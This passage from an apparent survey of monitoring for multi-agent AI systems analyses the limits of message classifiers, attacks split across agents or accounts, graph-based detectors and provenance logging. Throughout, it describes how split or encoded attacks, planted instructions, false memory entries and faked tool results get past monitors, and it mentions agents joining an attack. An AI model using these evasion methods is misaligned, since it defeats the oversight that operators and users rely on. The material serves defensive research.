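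Some systems check both a message's content and its route. In *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), a developer lists which agents may contact each other and what each may do, so ordinary code can stop a database agent from contacting the email service whatever its message contains. Combined with language-model checks of content, these rules reduced successful attacks by 71.5% to 86.3%, depending on which model the agents used. These figures cover both kinds of check, so we can't tell from them how much the content checks would achieve alone.

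### A limit that holds for every classifier

A better model would catch some of what these monitors missed. But in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, Hu and Wang prove a limit that applies to any classifier, however capable. The limit depends on how much harmful and harmless messages differ in the data the monitor receives.

The measure of this difference is the total variation distance. For every possible message, compare how often it occurs in harmful and in harmless traffic. Then add up the differences for all the messages that are more common in harmful traffic. The distance is 0 if both kinds of traffic contain the same messages equally often, and 1 if they have no message in common. The theorem is:

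true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance

To prove it, let P(m) be the probability of message m in harmful traffic, Q(m) its probability in harmless traffic, and f(m) the probability that the monitor flags m.

1. The true-positive rate is the sum of f(m) × P(m) over all messages, and the false-positive rate is the sum of f(m) × Q(m).
2. Subtracting one from the other gives the sum of f(m) × (P(m) − Q(m)).
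3. Messages that are more common in harmless traffic contribute zero or less to this sum, so leaving them out cannot make it smaller.
4. For the remaining messages, f(m) is at most 1, so replacing it with 1 cannot make the sum smaller either.
5. The result is the sum of P(m) − Q(m) over the messages that are more common in harmful traffic, which is the total variation distance.

The proof holds however the monitor computes f(m), so it applies to the most capable language model as well as to a four-line rule.

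Suppose that 15% of harmful messages and 10% of harmless ones contain the word "urgent", and that the two kinds are otherwise alike. The distance is then 0.05. A monitor that flags every urgent message has a recall of 15% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and this five-point gap is the largest that the theorem allows. At the same distance, an operator who tolerates only 1% false positives can never get a recall above 6%. In this example the recall would be only 1.5%, because "urgent" is the only clue and the monitor could flag just one urgent message in ten.

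The theorem also limits AUROC, the area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate. If the distance is d, recall cannot exceed either 100% or the false-positive rate plus d, so AUROC is at most ½ + d − ½d². For d = 0.05, that maximum is 0.549, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

If a detector reaches an AUROC of 0.80, the distance must be at least 0.30, so the messages contain evidence. A score of 0.50 doesn't show that the messages are indistinguishable, because the detector may be bad.

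Checking more messages can loosen this limit but doesn't remove it. Hu and Wang show that if a monitor stops a run at the first alarm, its recall over a run of K messages is at most K × (α + d), where α is the false-positive rate per message. With five messages, α = 1% and d = 0.05, recall is at most 30%, and about 5% of harmless runs would be stopped. Weak evidence in individual messages can therefore add up over a run. If the messages contain no evidence, more checks only produce more alarms, in harmless runs as often as in harmful ones.

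### Two coin flips

A second toy example shows how a pair of messages can contain evidence that is completely absent from each message alone. Two agents each send a single digit, 0 or 1. In harmless traffic, the digits are independent fair coin flips. In harmful traffic, each digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the two always match.

| Pair of digits | Harmless traffic | Harmful traffic |
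|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 0, 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 1, 0 | 25% | 0% |
| 1, 1 | 25% | 50% |

A monitor that reads one digit sees 0 and 1 equally often in both harmful and harmless traffic. The distance is 0, so its recall cannot exceed its false-positive rate. For pairs, the two matching rows are each 25 points more common in harmful traffic, which gives a distance of 0.5. A monitor that flags every matching pair catches all the harmful pairs, but also flags the half of the harmless pairs that match by chance. Seeing both messages makes detection possible here, but reliable detection would require pooling evidence from many pairs.

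### Harm split into pieces

The theorem doesn't show how similar harmful and harmless messages are in practice. Each piece of an attack may be harmless by itself but still longer or odder than usual, so the distance between attack messages and ordinary ones isn't necessarily small. Hu and Wang ran several experiments to find when a monitor no longer has evidence of an attack.

A classifier can score well on a benchmark without detecting harm. On R-Judge, a benchmark of safe and unsafe agent transcripts, a classifier that received only information about the transcripts' length reached an AUROC of 0.940, almost as good as one that read everything. Its AUROC fell to 0.5, which is chance level, when the harmful transcripts were as long as the harmless ones. A fair test therefore needs harmless cases that match the harmful ones in features such as length.

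In Hu and Wang's testbed, three agents each contributed a piece of text, and a final agent assembled the pieces into a program that steals passwords. Hu and Wang kept the program fixed and varied how much evidence each piece contained. A statistical monitor that checked one piece at a time had an AUROC between 0.86 and 1.00 while the pieces still looked suspicious, but its AUROC fell to 0.60 once they read like ordinary text. By the theorem, an AUROC of 0.60 means a distance of at least 0.10, so the pieces still contained some evidence. That evidence was of little practical use, because the monitor caught only 2% to 3% of these attacks even at a 10% false positive rate.

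A harder test used AgentDojo's own trained detector of planted instructions. The detector's AUROC was still 0.82 to 0.84 when an attack was only split into pieces, but it fell to about 0.50 when each piece also looked harmless. Joining the pieces into one long text did not help. A different monitor, which scored whether several pieces could be grouped and ordered into a single object, reached 1.000. That score comes from a constructed test, and real offices produce plenty of harmless documents in several parts, which the monitor might also flag.

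Hu and Wang also built a monitor, trained only on harmless traffic, that reads the pieces together. Its average AUROC was 0.874 when the hidden content was code. A stricter version that ignored formatting scored 0.956 on code but 0.406, worse than guessing, on a harmful instruction in plain language. The monitor had mostly learned to detect how much the text resembled a program, and the plain-language instruction did not resemble one. Even on code, the monitor caught only a quarter of the attacks at a 5% false positive rate.

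Two details in the paper's appendix weaken the case against single-message monitors. In the test that produced the 0.874, the statistical monitor of single pieces performed at chance, but a simple check for code in each piece scored 1.000. The individual messages therefore contained the evidence, but the statistical monitor measured the wrong features. In another test, with attacks split into two, three or five pieces, the single-piece monitor had an AUROC of 0.000, meaning that every harmful case scored lower than every harmless one. Reversing the scores would have separated them perfectly.

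These two results show that a particular detector was poor, not that detection was impossible. The AgentDojo result better supports the claim that the evidence was gone, though it too rests on the failure of one detector. The theorem doesn't depend on any of these results.

### Why reading all the pieces was not enough

If the harm lies in the combination, one possible remedy is to let the monitor read everything. Hu and Wang tested this on 50 attacks in which no single piece looked suspicious, with every alarm threshold set for a false-positive rate of 5%.

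| Monitor | Attacks blocked (of 50) |
|---|---|
| Reads one piece at a time | 0 |
| Reads all pieces as they stand | 0 |
| Reads all pieces and tries standard decodings | 0 |
| Reads all pieces and asks a language model to reconstruct the hidden content | 6 |
| AgentDojo's detector, applied to the whole trace | 10 |
| Reads all pieces with the right decoding supplied | 50 |

The monitors in the middle rows received every piece of the program, but in a form they did not recognise. Only the monitor that could decode the pieces back into the program blocked the attacks. When the attacks used a second published method of hiding the content, the monitor with decoding blocked all 50, and those without it again blocked none.

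The language model could detect more than its six blocks suggest. Hu and Wang also asked it whether the pieces concealed something, and its answer was yes for 76% of the attacks and 34% of the harmless traces. If these rates are representative, the theorem implies that the distance between the two kinds of trace is at least 0.42. So the full set of pieces contained evidence that a language model could use without the decoding. A check that flags a third of harmless work is useless by itself, but it might work as the first stage of a cascade.

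A company could not install the monitor that blocked everything, because Hu and Wang gave it in advance the family of encodings the attacker had used, and no real defender can count on knowing that. They present its performance as an upper bound on what is possible once someone has found the right way to read the pieces. The result does rule out one explanation for the other monitors' failures, that the assembled program was too subtle to recognise.

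Supplying the decoding also matters where agents write software. When the harmless traffic included ordinary code, a monitor that looked for code-like text without decoding it ranked that code as more suspicious than the disguised attack, so its AUROC was 0.090. With the decoding, the AUROC was 1.000.

The main experiments used attacks split into three pieces within a single run, and almost all of these attacks hid the same type of program. Hu and Wang leave open how their results apply to attacks spread over many sessions, to attackers who adapt fully to the monitor, and to harm that consists of plans, permissions or entries in a shared memory. A hidden program has a decoded form that plainly shows the harm, but the leak from Alpha to Gamma does not, because none of the five messages contains the name of C's principal.

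## What is gained by judging many messages, agents or accounts together?

When an attacker spreads a task over several accounts, no single conversation contains all of it. A monitor has to find the pieces among perhaps millions of unrelated conversations before it can judge them together, and it has to do this without making every customer wait. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor built for this problem. The monitor is stateful, meaning that it keeps evidence from earlier conversations and uses it to judge the next one. The paper's model case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025.

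### From one request to a group of conversations

For each new request, the system takes five steps:

1. An ordinary monitor, a language model that reads only the current conversation, scores how suspicious it is from 0 to 1.
2. Another model turns the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The system compares this embedding with the centre of every existing cluster of conversations, whichever accounts they came from. The conversation joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
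4. The cluster stores the conversation with its score, drops duplicates and ranks its entries by suspicion.
5. If the current score is high, or if enough suspicious entries from other sessions have built up, a second language model reads the conversation together with the cluster's most suspicious entries and decides whether to refuse the request. Otherwise the request goes through.

Evidence has built up when the highest few scores in the cluster each exceed a minimum and their sum exceeds a set threshold. Suppose three accounts send related requests that score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.45. An ordinary monitor with a threshold of 0.8 lets all three through. If the threshold for the sum of three scores is 1.2, their total of 1.35 triggers a review.

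The added steps barely change how long the ordinary monitor takes. Comparing the embedding with the cluster centres takes time in proportion to the number of clusters, and sorting the results adds a little. With 100,000 earlier conversations in 1,000 clusters, the system makes 1,000 quick comparisons per request, whereas comparing every conversation with every other would take about 10 billion. The call to the second language model is much slower, but few requests need it. In simulated traffic, about 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with the ordinary monitor alone, and the rest had to wait for the second model.

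### How much more the stateful monitor caught

Brown and colleagues took 50 hacking exercises, divided each among agents with separate conversations, and mixed these conversations into harmless coding and web traffic. Two monitors, both using the small model GPT-4.1 mini, received the conversations of the agents that did the pieces but not those of the agent that coordinated them.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
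|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests. Each request gives the monitor another chance to catch the attack, which helps explain why even the ordinary monitor caught more than half of them. The gain is clearest in the last two rows, where the ordinary monitor had to refuse twice as many harmless conversations to catch 85% of attacks.

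The decimals overstate how precise these results are. A gap of 11 percentage points is five or six attacks out of 50, and although the researchers repeated the test five times, they changed only the harmless traffic. The figures also don't clearly support their claim that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, because the tests at ten to one and a hundred to one used different thresholds.

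In the test at a hundred to one, the stateful monitor cut the reported time to detection by about a third, from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. This appears to be the 99th percentile, the number of steps that only the slowest 1% of cases exceed. Missed attacks are counted at their full length, and the monitor missed 15% of attacks in this setting. The figure may therefore mostly reflect the length of missed attacks, and it is a poor measure of how quickly the monitor catches a typical attack.

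### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six people then tried to beat successive versions of the monitor for two months. They could see its scores and clusters and made over 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. Their attempts revealed that related requests could land in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous conversations could stay in a cluster's memory long enough to cause false alarms. Brown and colleagues responded by drawing evidence from several nearby clusters and showing the second model only the highest-ranked entries.

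The monitor caught 82% of the 644 sessions in which attackers tried to mislead the second model with planted text. It also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, even though these don't divide up a task. People who work on a jailbreak try many variants, often from new accounts, and the variants end up in the same cluster. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, while a longer history within the same conversation helped only up to a point.

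The method's weakness is that it depends on attackers leaving several pieces of evidence that resemble one another. Brown and colleagues concede that someone who works hard at disguise can still hide evidence and complete part of a task. They also deliberately used a strict policy that counted hacking exercises as forbidden, and they warn that it may block legitimate security work. That risk seems especially high just after a serious software flaw becomes public, when many defenders ask similar questions at once.

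### How many of the flags are correct?

At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor refused about 400 of the 27,200 harmless conversations in a test that also included 272 harmful ones. The number of correct refusals is harder to work out, because recall here is the share of attacks caught, while the false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations refused. Suppose, generously, that the monitor refused every conversation in each attack it caught, and that all attacks had the same number of conversations. It would then have refused 65.8% of the 272 harmful conversations, or 179, and 31% of all its refusals would have been correct.

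Harmful conversations are probably much rarer than one in a hundred in real traffic. Suppose that one in 10,000 is harmful and that both rates stay the same. Out of a million conversations:

- 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags about 66 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the monitor flags about 14,700 of them.

With pooled evidence, only 66 of about 14,766 flags are correct, or 0.45%. The ordinary monitor, with its recall of 55%, would reach 0.37%. Pooling evidence raises the share of correct flags, but at this base rate more than 99% of flags are wrong with either monitor. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall more than 200-fold, to about 0.0066%, with no loss of recall.

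A provider could hardly refuse 14,700 harmless conversations to stop 66 harmful ones. It could use the flags to select 1.5% of traffic for a slower check, but that check would need evidence the first two models did not have.

### When harmless users ask for the same things

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder case, in which harmless users ask for exactly the pieces that an attacker needs. Three accounts that each ask for one piece may belong to three strangers, or to one person who combines the answers on a private computer. If the provider cannot link the accounts, its records are the same either way, so a monitor that relies on those records cannot distinguish the two cases. The total variation limit for a single message therefore also applies to the whole visible history.

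A monitor can still block some of these requests, and Sun and colleagues calculate how many harmless requests it would block as a result. In one of their examples, 91 harmful tasks consist of 365 pieces, and for each piece there is one harmless request that the monitor cannot tell apart from the attacker's.

1. To stop a task, it is enough to withhold one of its pieces.
2. Since the monitor doesn't know which request for that piece is the attacker's, it has to refuse both.
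3. Stopping all 91 tasks therefore means refusing 91 of the 365 harmless requests, or 25%.
4. If the monitor refuses only B harmless requests on average, the attacker's chance of completing the least protected task is at least 1 − B/91.

A monitor that may refuse only 1% of these harmless requests has B = 3.65, which leaves the attacker a 96% chance of success. This holds even for the best possible monitor, one that can identify exactly which piece each request supplies, as long as nothing about the accounts reveals the attacker. If the attacker can retry, the defender does worse.

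In the experiments, monitors were allowed to refuse at most 1% of such lookalike requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of the ten policies tested, including doing nothing, stopped the attacks within these limits. A monitor modelled on that of Brown and colleagues blocked nothing at the threshold chosen for it. Five of the eight scoring methods could separate requests for relevant pieces from unrelated traffic, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. But when they had to separate the attacker's requests from harmless requests for the same piece, all eight scored between 0.49 and 0.54, which is about chance. Four of them had seemed to do this almost perfectly until Sun and colleagues removed a standard opening that only the harmless requests contained.

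These results are compatible with the gains that Brown and colleagues found. Brown and colleagues used ordinary coding and browsing as their harmless traffic, so a group of suspicious conversations about one target stood out. Sun and colleagues built the harmless requests to match the attacker's. With one harmless lookalike per attack request, the best monitor within the limits let 40% of attacks succeed at the first attempt. With more than eleven, every such monitor let through at least 99%. Nobody knows how common such lookalikes are in real traffic.

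Sun and colleagues also include a hypothetical monitor that knows who combines the answers, and it stops every task without refusing any harmless requests. Providers could approximate this knowledge by verifying identities, requiring payment or issuing credentials that link a person's accounts without revealing their name. Each of these measures makes the service harder to use for people with a good reason to stay anonymous.

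### What other users give up

Pooling evidence reduces privacy even without identity checks. In Brown and colleagues' system, the second language model receives excerpts from other people's conversations, each with a session number and a suspicion score. The company already stores these conversations, but now it must keep the suspicious ones ready for comparison, and most of those are probably harmless. The system may also refuse a customer's request because of what strangers wrote. The company could not fully explain that refusal without disclosing the strangers' conversations, so the customer would find it difficult to appeal.

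Yang and colleagues note that a broader view helps a monitor find the source of an attack but concentrates sensitive data and control in one place. They include someone who controls the monitoring system among the possible attackers. An intruder who took over a cross-account monitor would find the most suspicious conversations of many customers already collected and sorted.

### Detectors that use the communication graph

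A company that runs its own agents can avoid some of this guesswork because it knows which agents exist and which of them exchange messages. It can represent them as a graph, with agents as nodes and the connections between them as edges.

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents agents as nodes in a graph and the links between them as edges. Each node holds an embedding of everything the agent has said so far, and each edge holds an embedding of the messages that have passed along it. After every round of discussion, a graph neural network, which combines each node's data with that of its neighbours, estimates which agents an attacker has compromised, and the system cuts those agents' outgoing edges. Wang and colleagues trained the network on runs in which the attackers were labelled.

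In a chain of GPT-4o mini agents answering common-sense questions, the share of agents that gave wrong or malicious answers rose from 29% to 46% over three rounds without the detector and ended at 27.5% with it. A detector trained on groups of eight agents also worked in a group of 65, where it reduced the share from 51% to 12%. But when attackers used tools to mislead agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku, more agents misbehaved with the detector than without it in all four network shapes. The detector also acts only after each round, when some agents may already have followed the attacker.

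*BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector on normal runs only, because labelled attacks are hard to obtain. The nodes are again agents, each represented by an embedding of its latest answer, and the edges are the channels between them. The detector combines an agent's own embedding with the average of its neighbours' embeddings and the average for the whole group. Training adds random noise to some embeddings to imitate compromised agents. In use, the detector gives an agent a high score if it differs from the rest. It accounts for time only as a series of rounds, and the system can cut connections after each round.

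G-Safeguard detected familiar types of attack better than BlindGuard, with an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00 against 0.60 to 0.94. But when Miao and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on planted instructions and tested it on false memories, its AUROC dropped to between 0.60 and 0.64, while BlindGuard reached 0.73 to 0.79. Every test had exactly three compromised agents and the system isolated the three agents with the highest scores, whereas a real operator wouldn't know how many to isolate.

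Outlier detection also assumes that most agents behave well. Most of the agents established on OpenAI's message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, so such a detector might have flagged the ones that didn't.

In *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026), other researchers tested G-Safeguard and BlindGuard in a recommendation system where agents represent users and items. G-Safeguard reduced the spread of false information among the user agents in every case, and BlindGuard reduced it moderately in most. Because the researchers rebuilt the graph and repeated G-Safeguard's training procedure for the new system, their result supports the method but doesn't show that a detector trained in one system works in another. *PropGuard* (2026), which proposes a competing detector, argues that existing ones depend too much on the task or network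 they were made for.

### Following influence from turn to turn

Agents also affect each other without sending messages, so *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) tracks four channels: messages, shared memory, tool results and the way agents carry out their work. It represents the agents as nodes in a graph, where each edge has a direction and a strength for every channel. The strength of an edge from agent A to agent B estimates how much A's activity helps predict what B does next, beyond what B's own history predicts. If B sends the same report every Monday whatever A does, A's estimated influence on the report is close to zero. The method needs no training on attacks or on normal runs.

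After each turn, CASPIAN puts the strengths into a table with a row and a column for every agent. It then computes the table's two largest singular values, which measure the strength of the two strongest patterns of influence. For example, the largest might rise from 1.5 to 2.0 and the second-largest from 0.6 to 1.5 in one turn.

1. Their sum grows from 2.1 to 3.5, so influence is increasing overall.
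2. The strongest pattern has grown too, from 1.5 to 2.0.
3. The ratio of the second to the first rises from 0.40 to 0.75. The second pattern is catching up, which Venkatesh and colleagues interpret as a sign that influence is reinforcing itself along several routes.

When all three happen together, the system enters a watch state. It raises an alarm immediately if there is also a strong enough path through the network and either an abrupt change in the ratio or a spread across channels. Otherwise it waits for a number of turns equal to 1 divided by the gap between the ratio and 1, rounded up. Here the gap is 0.25, so it waits four turns and raises an alarm if the warning signs hold for at least half of them.

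As the formulas are written, one of these conditions has no effect. The change in the ratio counts as abrupt if the relative change exceeds the absolute change, which is always true for a rising ratio that starts below 1. For example, a rise from 0.40 to 0.75 is a relative change of 0.875 and an absolute change of 0.35. Every system on watch therefore passes, and the spread across channels can never affect whether there is an alarm. Yet adding each of the two tests improved detection in the researchers' experiments, so their software may compute something slightly different.

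The following results are for agents connected through AutoGen, a common framework for multi-agent systems, with a false-positive rate of 5% for every detector.

| Detector | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|
| Language model reading one turn | 41% |
| Language model reading the last ten turns | 61% |
| Language model reading the full trace afterwards | 71% |
| G-Safeguard | 62% |
| BlindGuard | 65% |
| CASPIAN | 87% |

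The first three rows show how much seeing more of the trace helps a language model. CASPIAN did better still, and flagged 79% of attacks within five turns of their start. Its advantage also depended on seeing all the channels. Across all frameworks tested, it flagged 79% of attacks with all of them and 61% with messages alone.

CASPIAN's exact margin over other detectors is less certain. For another framework, LLM Debate, the comparison of detectors lists CASPIAN's detection rate as 84%, but the detailed results range from 72% to 76%. Even the lower figures beat every other detector in the comparison. The test set contained 558 attack scenarios and only 169 harmless ones, so a 5% false-positive rate means about eight false alarms. At that rate, if one run in 10,000 were an attack, fewer than 0.2% of CASPIAN's alarms would be correct. Venkatesh and colleagues have not tested attackers who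 adapt to the detector.

### Influence without authority

Venkatesh and colleagues call the influence "causal", but they define it as help in predicting another agent's behavior. Two agents that read the same web page may act alike, one after the other, even though neither affected the other. Strong influence can also come from legitimate authority, as when a lead agent hands out tasks and so shapes what all its workers do. CASPIAN had the most trouble identifying the agents that pass an attack on, because well-connected agents can look much like them.

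In the Alpha and Beta example, replacing Beta with a competitor leaves the embeddings and the graph unchanged, and A's messages predict C's bid equally well. Approval that comes too late is just as hard to detect. G-Safeguard ignores the order of the messages on an edge when it combines them. CASPIAN processes events in order, but it has no rule that the manager's approval must come before A sends the prices. A monitor that enforced such a rule would need a record of which company C works for, what the manager approved, and when.

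## What must be recorded to show where a message or an action came from?

To check the sales manager's rule, Alpha has to log more than the text of the five messages. A usable entry for step 4, in which A sends the three sentences to C, would look roughly like this:

| Field | Entry for step 4 |
|---|---|
| Sender and its principal | Agent A, for Alpha |
| Recipient and its principal | Agent C, for Beta |
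| Time | 10:05 |
| Tool call | Send a message containing the three sentences |
| Inputs used | B's answer in step 3 |
| Memory read or written | None |
| Task, and who delegated it | Send Beta the distributor prices; from the sales manager |
| Sender's permissions | Read and share the price file |
| Approval | Number 17, from the sales manager, 10:00 |
| Scope of the approval | These prices, to Beta, for selling Alpha's pumps |

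Three of the four harmful versions change this entry, but the version in which C has a hidden purpose changes nothing in the table. If C works for Gamma, the recipient's principal is different. If the manager approves late, the approval time is 10:10. If A may only read the file, the entry lists only read permission.

Some log fields need more detail than ordinary logs provide. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running copy of an agent its own identity, since otherwise nobody can tell which of several identical copies acted. They also recommend logging what an agent inferred from a message. In one example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference, and the chatbot passes the request on accurately but without a departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and books business class from the wrong city. No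 message is false, so an investigator can find the mistake only if the log includes the assumption.

The "inputs used" field is the hardest to fill in, because a language model reads its whole input at once and it is hard to tell which part shaped the output. To be safe, the log could list everything the agent had read so far, but after a day's work it would show almost every message as depending on almost every file.

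### Data, control and delegation

A provenance graph connects the events in a trace with edges that show how they depend on one another. A data edge means that content from one event went into another. A control edge means that one event triggered or permitted another, whether or not content passed between them. A delegation edge means that a person or agent gave an agent a task, or the authority to carry it out.

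The harmless version of the Alpha and Beta example has these edges:

| From | To | Kind | What passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price file | Step 1: A reads the file | Data | All prices |
| Step 1 | Step 2: A asks B for a summary | Data | The file's contents |
| Step 2 | Step 3: B answers | Data and control | The contents, and the request that made B answer |
| Step 3 | Step 4: A writes to C | Data | Three sentences |
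| Manager's approval | Step 4 | Control | Permission to send |
| Step 4 | Step 5: C enters a bid | Data | The distributor price |
| Customer's tender | Step 5 | Data | The quantity wanted |
| Sales manager | Agent A | Delegation | The task, and the right to share |
| Agent A | Agent B | Delegation | The summary |
| Beta | Agent C | Delegation | The task of bidding |

If Alpha recorded only data edges, the manager's approval would be missing from the graph, because none of its text appears in A's message. Delegation edges matter when one agent borrows another's authority. Suppose A is not allowed to share the prices, but another of Alpha's agents is, and A asks that agent to send them. Reid and colleagues describe this pattern, known in computer security as the confused deputy. The sending agent has the right permission, so its log entry looks fine. Only the edge from A to that agent shows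 that the request came from an agent without the authority to make it.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, also distinguishes what influenced an action from the evidence that supports it. A false entry in memory can cause an action without being evidence for it. In the AI Village, for example, the empty contact file explains the agents' long search but was never evidence that the contact list existed.

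### One query backwards and one forwards

Suppose that an auditor wants to know what C's bid was based on. The query starts at step 5 and follows the data edges backwards:

1. Step 5 received data from step 4 and from the customer's tender.
2. Step 4 received data from step 3.
3. Step 3 received data from step 2.
4. Step 2 received data from step 1.
5. Step 1 received data from the price file, where the search stops.

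The bid therefore depends on the tender and the restricted price file. This path is the same in the harmless version and in all four harmful ones, so finding it doesn't show whether anyone broke the rule. The auditor must also check the other edges along the path and the details in the log entries, such as whose agent C was and when the manager approved.

The forward query starts at the price file and collects everything the data edges lead to, which gives steps 1 to 5. Suppose B also saved its summary in a shared memory file, and a fourth agent read this file on Monday while writing a newsletter. The forward query's results would then include the newsletter, which the backward query from the bid would miss. After a leak, Alpha would need the forward query to work out whom to contact and which files to correct.

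Forward queries tend to return too much. For example, they may return the newsletter because its author had read the summary, even if the newsletter doesn't mention any price. Wang and colleagues' survey of traces calls a link a "candidate" when it shows only that content may have contributed, and most links out of a language model are probably candidates.

Both queries also depend on correct times. If the clock in Alpha's approval system is six minutes slow, an approval given at 10:10 is recorded as 10:04 and seems to come before the message sent at 10:05. Alpha could avoid this by requiring A to quote the approval's number in the log entry for step 4. A could then quote only an approval that already exists, provided that the system issues unpredictable numbers and A cannot alter the entry later.

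### Recording where each value came from

In a running system, software has to collect the edges. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) records one for every argument of a tool call. An argument is a value the agent fills in, such as the recipient or the amount of a payment. The system prompts the agent's own model to label each value with its source and with whether the model copied, derived or generated it. It removes these labels before the tool runs, so the tool receives an ordinary call.

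Agent-Sentry treats some sources as trusted, such as the user's request, and others as untrusted, such as incoming email. It then counts the untrusted hops behind each value, which is the number of untrusted sources in a row that led to it. Suppose that a user asks an agent to pay a bill that arrived by email:

1. The agent takes the account number from a web page, which is untrusted. That is one hop.
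2. It found the address of the page in the email, which is also untrusted. That makes two.
3. It opened the email because of the user's request, which is trusted, so the count stops at two.

If a value has several sources, the system counts the hops in the longest chain. Sequeira and colleagues regard two or more hops as a sign of a planted instruction that has passed through several documents. But the ordinary bill in this example also has two hops. The hop count is only one of 17 features that a trained classifier uses to allow an action, block it or mark it as ambiguous. The system compares the values in ambiguous actions with those from earlier harmless runs. If an action is still ambiguous, a language model compares it with the user's request.

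One of the office tasks in Agent-Sentry shows why the origin of a value helps. In one run, the user wants the agent to email a certain colleague. In another, the user only asks it to delete a calendar event, but a planted instruction tells it to email the same colleague. A list of permitted addresses has to allow both emails or block both. Agent-Sentry detects that the address in the second run came from a document and not from the user, so it passes the action to the language model, which finds no request to email anyone and blocks it.

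| Test | Version | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own benchmark of 5,380 traces, cross-validated | Trained classifier | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| AgentDojo and the similar AgentDyn, same traces for fitting and testing | Hand-built rules | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, no traces from them used in fitting | Trained classifier | 90.9% | 64.4% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, no traces from them used in fitting | Hand-built rules | 95.0% | 79.1% |

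The second row, which contains the paper's headline numbers, mainly shows how well the rules describe traces the researchers had already fitted them to. The last two rows better indicate how the system would do in a new office. In those rows, the hand-built rules stopped 21% of harmless runs and the trained classifier stopped 36%. Many of the tasks resemble "read the payments file and pay the bill". The account number comes from an untrusted file, as in an attack, but the user wants the agent to use it.

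The language model alone also did nearly as well as the full system, blocking 95.4% of attacks and allowing 98.0% of harmless runs on the researchers' own benchmark. This suggests that the structural checks contribute more speed than accuracy. The full system needed the language model for only 3.1% of actions and added about 0.07 seconds to a run, compared with 2.4 seconds for the language model alone. The test doesn't show how well the language model would work without provenance, because its input included the source of each value. Its performance also depended on its prompt, and with an untuned one it blocked only 75.5% of attacks and allowed 82.0% of harmless runs.

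All these tests concern planted instructions, not coordination among agents. A developer could presumably treat messages from other agents as another untrusted source, but these figures don't show how well that would work.

### Joining messages to what the computer did

An agent's messages can leave out what its actions did to the computer. Wei, Shen and colleagues address this in *Abstracting and Tracking Semantic Flow among Agents for Threat Detection* with MAScope, a system that combines two records. One contains the agents' messages and tool calls. The other is the operating system's log of the programs that start, the files they open and the network connections they make. MAScope matches entries across the two records by time and by shared identifiers, such as a process number or a file path. A language model identifies sensitive items such as login keys.

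MAScope then checks the history of each file and network address against three policies. Actions must fit the user's request, secret data must not reach an unauthorised destination, and each agent must stay within its role.

In MAScope's case study, one agent downloads a configuration document, another uses it to update a script, and a third runs the script. These steps are all part of the job, but the document is malicious, and the altered script reads a private login key and sends it to an outside server. MAScope connects the download to the script and the script to the outgoing key, and raises an alarm under the first two policies. The evaluation consists only of this case study, so there are no detection or false-alarm rates.

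The operating system's record is useful because it doesn't rely on the agent's account of events. It could expose faked tool results such as those in the OpenAI transcripts, if the agents cannot alter it too. Matching its entries to messages by time is probably less reliable when many agents share one process, because several entries may fit the same message.

### Including memory and delegation

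Agent-Sentry's graph contains only the user's request and the tool calls. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader graph called Agent-BOM, after the bill of materials that lists a product's parts. Its nodes include things that outlast a run, such as models, tools and long-term memory, as well as what happens during a run, including goals, reasoning, decisions and actions. Its edges represent messages, delegation and shared memory. The log can also record details such as whether the receiving system had verified the sender and whether the user had confirmed an action.

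An auditing rule in this system specifies where to start, what to trace backwards, what to trace forwards, and which conditions make the result a violation. Alpha could write a rule that starts at every message to another company, traces it back to any restricted file and forward to what the recipient did, and reports a violation if no valid approval came first.

Li and colleagues built the graph for OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, and staged four attacks that together cover the ten risks on a list by the security organisation OWASP. In one attack, a malicious agent tells another agent to send emails without asking the user. The second agent stores this in its memory as a user preference. When the user asks for an email in a later run, the agent sends it without confirmation. To someone who read only the later run, the agent would seem to be following its user's preference. The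 backward query traces the email to the memory entry and then to the malicious agent.

The researchers reconstructed the path in all four attacks but report no detection or false-alarm rates, so we don't know how many harmless runs would match the same rules. Some of the conditions also require a judgement about content, such as whether a goal has drifted from the original request. A language model or a person has to make that judgement and may get it wrong.

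### Missing and false entries

If a framework doesn't log how it assembled a model's input, or when an agent read from memory, the path breaks at that point. When an auditor's query finds no path between two events, the events may be unrelated or the log may have a gap. Agent-Sentry handles part of this problem by treating any source it cannot identify as hostile. This is safer, but it presumably causes some false alarms.

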